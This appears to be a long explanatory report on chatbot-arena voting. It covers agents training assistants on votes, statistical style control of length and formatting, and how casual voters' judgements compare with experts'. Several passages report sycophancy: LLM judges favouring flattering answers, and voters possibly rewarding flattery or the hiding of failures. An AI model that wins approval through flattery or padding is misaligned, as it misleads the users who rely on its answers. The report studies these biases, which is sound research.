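The index runs from −100 to 100, and a question the model declines to answer counts as 0. A model that gets 15% right and 75% wrong scores −60. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark, only three of 36 models scored above zero.

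StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is safer. The table shows each assistant's scores before and after the second round.

| Assistant trained by | MASK honesty | AA-Omniscience | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.6 → 69.7 | −66.2 → −64.0 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | 70.9 → 69.7 | −66.5 → −65.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
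| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 63.0 → 79.3 | −61.5 → −57.3 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 60.3 → 64.4 | −60.5 → −61.3 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.8 → 67.7 | −65.7 → −65.8 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 62.3 → 64.5 | −64.8 → −63.5 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.1 → 72.5 | −53.5 → −63.3 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.3 → 68.0 | −63.7 → −62.2 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.7 → 72.6 | −45.2 → −49.2 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
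| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 72.2 → 70.1 | −65.0 → −67.0 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

The two most striking changes were in the MiniMax-trained assistant, which became much more willing to help with harmful requests and had by far the largest rise in honesty. Its agent did not train on votes, so neither change can be attributed to the votes.

The MiniMax-trained assistant's higher honesty score may not mean that it became more honest. Ren and colleagues do not count an answer as a lie if it is evasive or if the model shows no consistent belief, so a model can score higher by becoming less clear. The base model scored 83.6, higher than any of the assistants, because it seldom answered coherently. The MiniMax-trained assistant had also become unclear on a multiple-choice test of social bias, where it gave no recognisable choice on 1,877 of 5,000 questions.

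Honesty rose for six of the ten assistants. Among the nine whose agents used votes, it rose for five and fell for four. All the falls were about 2 points or less, well within the margin of error for a test with 1,000 examples, while three of the rises were above 4 points. Of the four vote-trained assistants that gained most with voters, three became slightly less honest and one became more honest. There is no sign in these figures that learning from a few hundred votes makes a model lie more under pressure. But MASK does not test whether a model flatters its user or hides its own failures, habits that voters seem more likely to reward.

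AA-Omniscience rose for five assistants and fell for five. Without the MiniMax-trained assistant, it rose for four and fell for five. Most changes were too small to mean much. The exception is the GLM-trained assistant, whose index fell by almost 10 points. The index would fall that much if the assistant gave wrong answers to 59 questions, out of 600, that it had previously declined to answer. Huang and colleagues report only the index, so the fall could also come from fewer correct answers.

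The Kimi-trained assistant had the next-largest fall, and these two also had the largest rises in honesty among the nine. The results are compatible because a model that guesses more often will make more mistakes without stating anything it believes to be false.

On harmful requests, six of the nine assistants became safer, two became very slightly less safe and one did not change. The DeepSeek-trained assistant gave much less help with harmful requests than before, even though its new system prompt included an instruction never to refuse a harmless one. On FORTRESS, a test of risks to national security and public safety, five of the nine improved and four got worse.

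The clearest safety problem among the vote-trained assistants was the MiMo-trained assistant's drop from 84.7% to 56.5% on the test of social bias. It often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing anyone. No other vote-trained assistant moved by more than about 3 points on this test, and the MiMo-trained one had not become more popular with voters, which makes it less likely that votes taught it to prefer definite answers.

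### The missing control group

Huang and colleagues write in their summary that feedback from people "helped most agents", but they concede in their discussion that the comparisons "do not isolate the effect of human feedback". Every agent that trained on votes also had three more days and up to 500 more GPU-hours, and no group had the extra time without the votes. The MiniMax-trained assistant comes closest to such a comparison, but it is a single case, and its agent could still look at the battles.

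The measurements are also imprecise. On average, each model's rating was based on about 145 votes in the first arena and 200 in the second, but Arena wants at least 1,000 before it ranks a model. NVIDIA Instruct joined the first arena only on its third day, and its rating there has a 95% interval of 990 to 1,200. An error in that rating affects all ten gaps. If the first arena overrated NVIDIA Instruct by 30 points, every gain is 30 points too large, and only five of the ten assistants really gained. Four of those five would be assistants trained on votes. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, only the DeepSeek-trained assistant's gain is clearly larger than the margin of error.

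Each agent ran only once, from a single base model, so luck in training may explain some of the differences between agents. The old and new assistants never competed in the same arena, and the second arena had different questions. The agents' own tests could not replace a direct comparison. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had an LLM judge compare its new assistant with a previous version on 34 held-out battles, and the new one won 5, lost 1 and tied 28. Kimi K3 had 24 lost battles judged again and counted 8 wins, 4 losses and 12 ties. Both assistants then did slightly worse with voters.

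Isolating the effect of the votes would require each agent to repeat the second round under three conditions, with the same starting point and budget each time. The agent would receive its battles with the votes in the first condition, the same questions and answers without the votes in the second, and no battles in the third. Comparing the first two conditions would show what the votes add, and comparing the last two would show what an agent learns from seeing visitors' questions and other models' answers. Several runs under each condition would show how much the results vary by chance.

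Visitors should then compare the resulting assistants directly in one arena, so that errors in NVIDIA Instruct's rating can't affect the result. If training on votes added 28 points, distinguishing that effect from an even split would take about 600 decided votes between the assistants trained with vote data and those trained without it. An effect of 10 points would take about 4,600.

Huang and colleagues put the cost of their whole study at about $47,000 at cloud prices. At the same rates, one more group of ten agents in the second round would cost about $10,000, not counting the evaluation.

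## How length, formatting and tone win votes

In RSI Arena the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and some agents responded by making their assistants write more. Arena's operators had noticed a similar preference among their own voters two years earlier. In August 2024 many users wondered why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked above Claude models that seemed better in practice. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed this partly to length and formatting, and introduced style control.

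### How style control works

For each battle, the software counts four things in both answers: tokens, headers, list items and passages in bold. It turns each pair of counts into a relative difference:

difference = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

If one answer has 40 tokens and the other 20, the difference is 20/60, or 0.33. With 520 and 500 tokens it is 20/1,020, or 0.02, because 20 extra tokens hardly matter in a long answer. The software then rescales the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. These rescaled differences, z, go into the Bradley–Terry formula next to the scores:

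log-odds that A beats B = (R_A − R_B)/174 + w₁ × z(length) + w₂ × z(headers) + w₃ × z(lists) + w₄ × z(bold)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing, and dividing by 174 converts arena points into log-odds. The fit estimates all the scores and the four weights together. The style-controlled ranking uses only the scores, so it predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

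In 2024 the weight for length was 0.249. When two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer therefore has a 56% chance of winning (odds of e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1). That advantage is equivalent to about 43 arena points (0.249 × 174). The weights for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) were equivalent to 3 to 5 points each.

The fit gives each model its own score, so the weight on length depends mainly on whether a model does better against the same opponents when its answer is longer than usual. The weight therefore reflects little of any tendency for good models to write long answers.

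### Which models moved

The table shows the ranks of six models in August 2024, unadjusted and then adjusted for length alone, for formatting alone, and for both. The last column covers only the prompts that LMSYS classed as hard.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
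| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models fell and the Claude models rose, as users had expected, while the leader stayed first. Formatting made more difference to Claude 3 Opus than length did. The formatting weights look tiny because long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the fit divides the effect among these features. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

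Style control was optional until May 2025, when it became the default view. Anyone can repeat the calculation with *Arena-Rank*, Arena's open-source ranking software, which includes a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard.

### Enthusiasm and emojis

By April 2025, new models' answers had become noticeably more emotional. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji count and tone to the statistical model behind the ranking, using a Gemini model to sort tone into five classes from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok 3 and the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for voters fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

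Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Most of this advantage disappeared once the fit controlled for length, formatting and model strength. Assuming LMArena scaled tone the same way as length, one standard deviation of very positive tone added about 5 points, compared with 41 for length. Emojis had a weight of −0.004, so they had almost no effect on votes by themselves, although Surge lists them among the easiest ways to climb the ranking.

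Arena's results support its conclusion that voters prefer positive emotion to dry facts, but not its conclusion that they also prefer negative emotion. Neutral answers beat mildly negative ones 64% of the time. They lost narrowly to very negative ones, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

Tone is also hard to separate from quality. LMArena's example of a negative answer criticises the way the user worded a puzzle about a girl's sisters, then says she has seven when she has one. A voter could reject that answer for its tone or for its mistake.

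### Newer estimates

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found in July 2025 that the style weights had stayed fairly stable. Huang and colleagues produced the newest estimates by applying the same method to the votes from their two rounds of RSI Arena in October 2026.

| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
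| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The individual weights in RSI Arena are unreliable because its two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes. The 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.036 to 0.370, and bold text had a large effect in the first round but none in the second. The combined effect is steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win 66% of votes in the first round and 67% in the second, compared with 58% on Arena in 2024. Style may have mattered more in RSI Arena because some assistants wrote only a few sentences, so one standard deviation covered a bigger difference. Adjusting for style in the first round narrowed the range of the ten assistants' ratings from 365 points to 208.

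Voters show similar tastes on a chat service run by Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations. Registered users of the service occasionally compare their current model with another one mid-conversation. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for style moved Google's wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without formatting, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone.

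These weights do not apply to every task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company noticed that style had different effects in answers based on web searches, and returned the search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry formula while it studied those effects.

Arena has also used the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to style. In 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary single-model chats into battles. The answer on the left had an advantage in these battles, as did models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each effect to the fit.

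### Does the adjustment remove real quality?

A long answer may win because it is better. In an example from LMSYS, a model that works through a mathematics problem step by step writes more and is more often right. Style control cannot distinguish such an answer from a padded one, because its weights come from observed votes and not from an experiment that changes only the length. In 2024 LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

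RSI Arena shows that the adjustment can favor short answers too much. In the first round, many of the DeepSeek-trained assistant's very short answers were probably incomplete, yet the adjustment raised its score by 91 points, which still left it in last place.

Scale AI's users similarly tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed the model was thinking harder. That assumption was sometimes right, and Claude models with extended thinking beat the versions without it on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking from second place to seventh, which may have penalised it for the thinking that improved its answers.

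Some evidence suggests that longer answers win votes partly because stronger models tend to write them. In a personal analysis of Arena's 140k release, Liu (2026) predicted votes from eleven simple text features, such as word count and paragraph count. Given one random win and one random loss, the predictor ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In battles between models with similar overall win rates, this fell to 58.5%, and the weight of word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14.

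In close battles, style predicted the winner better than the models' overall win rates did, and Liu concludes from this that the top of the leaderboard has become a "beauty pageant". But Liu had selected those battles because the models' win rates were similar, so the win rates could hardly have predicted much. The 58.5% figure means that style helps decide some close votes, but that they depend mostly on things the eleven features don't cover.

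The value of extra length also depends on what the reader wants. Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that long answers seem slightly better to arena visitors because they contain more facts. Someone debugging a program wants the model that solves the problem fastest, which is usually one that writes less. On this view, background that appeals to an arena visitor can get in the programmer's way, so no single weight on length can be right for both.

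### What the adjustment misses

A short, plainly formatted answer can still be empty. Counting tokens and headers does not detect flattery, needless jargon, vague claims or a confident tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to running the missing randomised trial. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one of the features, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. For every feature except vagueness, the judges were paid online workers who had to explain their choices. The researchers then compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

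Across the five features, the paid workers slightly preferred the plainer version, with an average correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choice, but they liked lists about as much as the reward models did. Arena voters may therefore be rewarding the extra content in long answers more than the padding. The paid workers may also have read more carefully than casual voters do, and so been less swayed by padding.

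The reward models' preferences clearly differed from people's. For a strong reward model, the average correlation was +0.36, and across all the pairs the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people were evenly split, so a developer who replaces voters with an LLM judge may end up with more flattery. *Style Outweighs Substance* also found that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

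Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the reward models' training data, a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn such a pattern as a shortcut and apply it where people would not. The test recorded which version scored higher, but not by how much. A reward model with a tiny bias towards jargon would score the version with jargon higher in nearly every pair that differed in nothing else, so the test's results may exaggerate how strongly training would push an assistant towards jargon.

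Adding more features to the fit would account for some of what style control misses, but only if software can count those features. Liu included a simple sycophancy score and found no effect on votes, though such a score could easily miss an answer that quietly accepts a user's mistake.

Bakshi and colleagues also found that voters separate two models more sharply when their answers look alike. In the 140k release, each standard deviation of extra similarity in length and formatting made votes 1.09 times as decisive. Style control cannot capture this effect by adding terms, because those terms shift the odds towards one answer or the other, while the method still gives a particular gap in quality the same weight in every battle.

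### Correcting the training side

An evaluator can adjust for style after the votes are in. Arena keeps the votes, so it can publish rankings with and without the adjustment and refit old votes if it finds a better list of features. A developer who has trained a model on raw votes can't remove the effect of style afterwards, because the model has already learned to write the way voters like. Style control may lower that model's rank, but its users will still get the long answers. With β at 0.1, preference optimisation could, at its optimum, multiply the odds of an answer one standard deviation longer by e^2.49, or about 12. To avoid that, a developer has to correct the votes or the reward model before training.

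A developer can copy style control by adding a length term when fitting the reward model, then dropping the term and training the assistant on the remaining reward. This is harder than on a leaderboard, where a model's score cannot change with the length of a particular answer. A reward model can detect the length of each answer, so the main reward may still include the length effect. The developer needs an extra constraint to keep that effect out. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite ODIN, a 2024 method that tries to separate such features from the rest of the reward.

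A simpler option is to train only on pairs of similar length. Arena's 140k release makes this easy because it includes token and formatting counts for every conversation. However, a developer who kept only pairs within a factor of 1.2 in length would have discarded at least 78% of RSI Arena's 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Among the remaining votes (at most 220), the longer answer still won 57%. Matching on length also doesn't control for jargon or lists.

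Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs instead of removing old ones. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as heavy jargon, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The reward models then learned to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewritten one. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the reward models from drifting too far towards artificial text.

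This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, the feature with the largest weight on Arena's leaderboard. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The main drawbacks were the rewriting, an extra round of training, and greater disagreement on the other two features, which rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

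The overcorrection probably happened because the new pairs always put the feature in the worse answer, which taught the reward model to penalize lists rather than ignore them. Balanced pairs would add the feature to the better answer just as often. For sycophancy, the higher disagreement with people may not be a loss. The reward models already rewarded flattering answers less than people did, and the new training widened that gap. A developer who wants an assistant that tells users the truth might welcome that result, even though it counts as an error when human preference is the standard.

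Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the corrected reward models only on single questions in English, and they used RewardBench scores as a rough stand-in for the quality of an assistant trained with those models. A fuller test would be to train one assistant on raw arena votes and another on corrected ones, then compare their answers for length, accuracy and usefulness.

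## Do casual voters and experts pick the same answers?

Style control can remove the advantage that longer answers have, but it can't correct votes for wrong answers. To find out how often voters choose badly, some researchers have had experts judge the same pairs of answers. Others have built arenas where only specialists vote.

### The platform's own check

LMSYS made the first comparison in its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena. It randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, read the prompts and answers without knowing the models' names, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The table shows how often each pair of judges chose the same answer.

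| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The last column is necessary because experts make mistakes too. Suppose every comparison has one right choice and two experts agree 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each expert is right about 89% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. A voter who agrees with each expert 75% of the time is then right about 82% of the time, 7 percentage points less often than an expert. If we treated one expert's choices as the truth, we would conclude that the voter was wrong 25% of the time.

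By this measure, voters did well on the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where expert 2 agreed with them more often than with expert 1. They did clearly worse on the battles with Llama-2-13B. LMSYS found that the experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts without a single right answer. It attributed the extra disagreement with voters mostly to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. It concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

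The choice of models makes this a weak test, however. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 83% to 89% of the battles, so someone who always picked it without reading would have agreed with each expert more often than the real voters did. Statisticians correct for such lopsided choices with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Voters favoured GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and expert 1 did so 89.4% of the time. Two people choosing independently at those rates would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of cases. Voters and expert 1 actually agreed in 72.8%, so kappa is about zero. Across both sets of battles, kappa averages roughly 0.2 between voters and experts and 0.3 between the two experts. These figures are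 rough because they ignore ties, but they are much less reassuring than the raw agreement percentages.

### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about twice the rate of disagreement that LMSYS had found. If voters had only two options and picked at random, Surge would have disagreed with about half of their votes. But voters have four options, so some of the disagreements may be between a vote for one answer and a tie.

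Surge does not say in its essay how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, or whether the judges knew the models' names and the original votes. It also does not report how often two of its judges agreed. If most of the votes came from battles between models of nearly equal quality, two careful experts might also have disagreed on half of them.

The essay describes two votes in detail. In one, the winning answer named the wrong moment in *The Wizard of Oz* for one of Dorothy's lines, and the losing answer had it right. In the other, the winner claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area (117 square inches versus about 64). Surge says the voter chose this answer because it looked more confident, but the vote doesn't include a reason. Both cases involve factual mistakes rather than differences in taste, but Surge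 picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

Surge also complains that the site has no quality control. LMSYS's 2024 paper does describe a filter that looks for voters whose choices differ too much from past votes on the same models. In a test, the filter caught 13 of 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary voters. It cannot detect a careless voter who makes the same mistakes as everyone else.

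### Emotional support and research reports

Later studies have tested topics where an answer can be pleasant but poor. Most of these studies used paid online workers instead of casual voters.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts and a varying number of crowdworkers answered the same 21 questions about how supportive the replies were. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the questions. In one set of conversations, the experts marked some replies as dismissive, including one that told an unhappy person that everyone wishes things were different. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated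 the person's feelings or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two LLM judges scored about 9,000 replies on how much they soothed the writer, reframed the situation, and endorsed the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame. The model endorsed more and reframed less as a friend than it did without special instructions, and it did the reverse as a therapist.

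Ninety-four American adults then rated 90 of the replies, and two raters with clinical training independently rated 60 of them. The lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. Unlike arena voters, they were also asked to look for endorsement. By majority vote, they noticed 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both trained raters had marked.

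The table shows weighted kappas from both studies, which treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.

| What people judged | Lay raters and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, median of 21 questions (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Soothing (Chi and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Reframing (Chi and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Endorsement (Chi and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.40 |

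Kumar and colleagues give the crowd's median as 0.33 in their results and 0.20 in their discussion, but their figures for the individual questions support 0.33. In both studies, experts mostly agreed with each other much more than they did with lay raters. The exception is endorsement, on which the two trained raters often disagreed. The 60% detection rate avoids this problem by counting only the instances on which they agreed, but with 30 instances the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

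The kappas for Chi and colleagues' study also overstate how well an individual lay rater agrees with experts, because they compare an average over about three lay raters with an average over two experts. Each arena vote is one person's judgement, and individual lay raters in the study hardly agreed with one another about endorsement, with a reliability of 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Even experts often disagree about long research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts to rank AI systems' reports on computer science questions. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55.0% of the time, where a tie from just one of them counted as a disagreement. They agreed more often when the systems clearly differed in quality, which may partly explain why Surge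 and LMSYS arrived at such different figures.

Hwang and colleagues also varied how well the experts knew the subject. Near-experts judged reports on existing questions close to their field, and deep experts judged reports on questions they had written themselves, ideally from their own research. An LLM judge's scores matched the preferences of near-experts in 65.0% of 60 pairs and those of deep experts in 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference, although near-experts were also more willing to change their minds when they saw the judge's reasons. If the difference is real, the measured gap between casual voters and experts will depend on how specialised the experts are.

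### Many disagreements, one ranking

People who disagree on many individual answers can still rank the models in the same order. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found this in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so the main comparison uses 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and on another 14.4% one group chose a winner while the other called a tie. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because pairs on which each group agrees internally are probably easier than most. The crowdworkers and experts still ranked the six models identically.

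Jha found almost the same rate of opposite winners, 8.5%, on 246 comparisons from MT-bench, where the two groups were the benchmark's creators and recruited experts. The prompts and models were different, so the two rates are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that crowdworkers may contradict experts about as often as two groups of experts contradict each other.

Experts and casual voters can rank models the same way even when they disagree on individual comparisons, because opposite disagreements cancel out. Suppose both groups judge the same 1,000 comparisons between models A and B, and the experts choose A in 600 of them. The casual voters choose B in 100 of those 600, but they also choose A in 100 of the 400 where the experts chose B. The two groups disagree on 200 comparisons, yet each gives A 600 votes.

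Careless mistakes only partly cancel out, because the better model has more votes to lose. If voters pick the wrong answer at random in 20% of comparisons, A keeps 480 of its 600 votes and gains 80 from B, for a total of 560. A still leads, but by less. The check by LMSYS fits this pattern. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the battles against Llama-2-13B and 76% of those against GPT-3.5-Turbo, whereas the experts on average gave it 88% and 86%. An operator can make up for random mistakes by collecting more votes, but needs nearly three times as many to establish that A is better when its win rate is 56% instead of 60%.

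Jha warns against relying on identical rankings, since six models leave a lot of room between neighbours. Replacing experts with crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, but did not. Jha calculated the chance that at least one model would move if the models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

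| Models in the ranking | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one changes place | 28% | 86% | 99.97% |

By Jha's figures, any two models within 4.3 percentage points have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the judges change. That gap is roughly 30 Arena points, twice the distance between the first and tenth models in the September 2026 ranking. If casual voters differ from experts as much as the MultiPref crowdworkers did, the order at the top depends partly on who votes, however many votes Arena collects. A model with a 100-point lead would almost certainly stay ahead whichever group voted.

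Disagreements between casual voters and experts affect training more than evaluation, because a reward model learns from individual answers. Random mistakes are still fairly harmless, since the reward model trains on many similar examples and the mistakes mostly weaken the preferences it learns. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose casual voters wrongly prefer bold answers to medical questions and cautious answers to legal ones. If model A is bold on both subjects and model B is cautious on both, A gains undeserved votes on medicine and loses deserved ones on law, so its overall score may be exactly right. A reward model trained on the same votes would learn both mistakes, and the assistant trained with it would become too bold about medicine and too cautious about law.

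Jha makes a similar argument about reward models but presents it as a conjecture, having tested only LLM judges. All three judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues report results consistent with this. Their automatic scores correlated with experts' preferences at 0.40 when ranking whole systems, but at only 0.25 on individual reports.

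### Arenas where experts vote

Several research groups have copied the arena format but restricted who may vote. On *SciArena*, researchers compare answers that cite scientific papers, and have cast more than 20,000 votes on 47 models. After the first 13,000 votes, from 102 researchers, OpenAI's o3 ranked first, ahead of Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *SciArena lets scientists compare LLMs on real research questions*. On Scale AI's chat service, whose users come from many professions, o3 had ranked ninth before any adjustment for style.

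Doctors and other clinicians vote on *MedArena* (2026). By November 2025, 357 of them had compared answers from 12 models, and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. They ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet last. They also preferred GPT-4o to o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Each model appeared in about 260 of the 1,571 comparisons, so small differences in rank are unreliable.

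*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers compare literature reviews on topics they knew. They were told not to give too much weight to fluent writing. AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts (23.0%). GPT-5.2 was the best AI system, 220 points behind the human drafts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was last. On *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 active researchers cast over 6,000 votes on research ideas written by AI. Fourteen LLM judges matched their overall preferences only 60% to 73% of the time, so an LLM judge is not yet a reliable substitute for these experts.

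These rankings differ from the general ones partly because the tasks differ. Writing a literature review depends heavily on searching for papers. The systems that Zhao and colleagues classed as agents did much better than plain language models, and used on average 15 times as much text per review. Casual voters might have ranked the same reviews in a similar order.

The same difficulty affects Arena's expert category, introduced in November 2025 for hard prompts from people who seem to be specialists. Arena identifies them by their prompts and doesn't check their credentials. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared this category with the general ranking for 139 models, using style control in both. Most changes were modest. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, and the others lost a median of 9. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points and Grok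 4.1 lost 25. The two were almost level in the general ranking, at 1460 and 1465, while on expert prompts Opus led by 105 points, enough to win 65% of decided comparisons.

An expert category is therefore useful for choosing between two leading models, especially for a company whose staff ask difficult questions. It does not show whether experts and casual voters disagreed about the same answers, since hard prompts could have favoured Opus no matter who voted. Experts in different fields may also have different favourites. GPT-4o was in the top three among clinicians, but versions of it lost 29 to 39 points in LMArena's expert category.

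*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the voter's effect from the question's. Scale AI has its users' résumés, so the researchers could sort about 108,000 battles by the voter's profession, including law and medicine. Profession had a statistically significant effect on which models people preferred, even after the researchers controlled for the prompt's topic. By a rough calculation from the paper's test statistics, a voter's profession shifted the gap between two models by about 15 arena points on average, or about 10 with topic controlled. These shifts are small but could reorder a top ten with closely spaced scores.

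On coding prompts, software engineers gave all four Claude 4.5 models much higher ratings than other users did. Gu and colleagues did not publish a separate ranking for lawyers in this analysis, but they found that legal professionals use chatbots for drafting and revising more than other people do, and that 51% of their prompts about law were highly difficult. Even with topic controlled, some of the effect of profession may therefore come from experts asking harder questions.

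### Voters have become harder to please

Voters' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had many battles in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

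But voters favored the stronger model about as often throughout 2024. Its share of decisive votes changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Chen and colleagues explain that voters click "both are bad" if neither answer meets their threshold for a good answer, and otherwise pick the better one. Better models raise voters' expectations, and with them the threshold, but voters don't need the threshold to compare two answers.

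The same voters became stricter over time, so a change in who votes does not explain the trend. New voters were also stricter from their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been. Harder prompts are another possible cause, but the trend persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for language, content and difficulty. The battle log does not include the prompts, so these controls relied on labels and may have missed some of the change in prompts.

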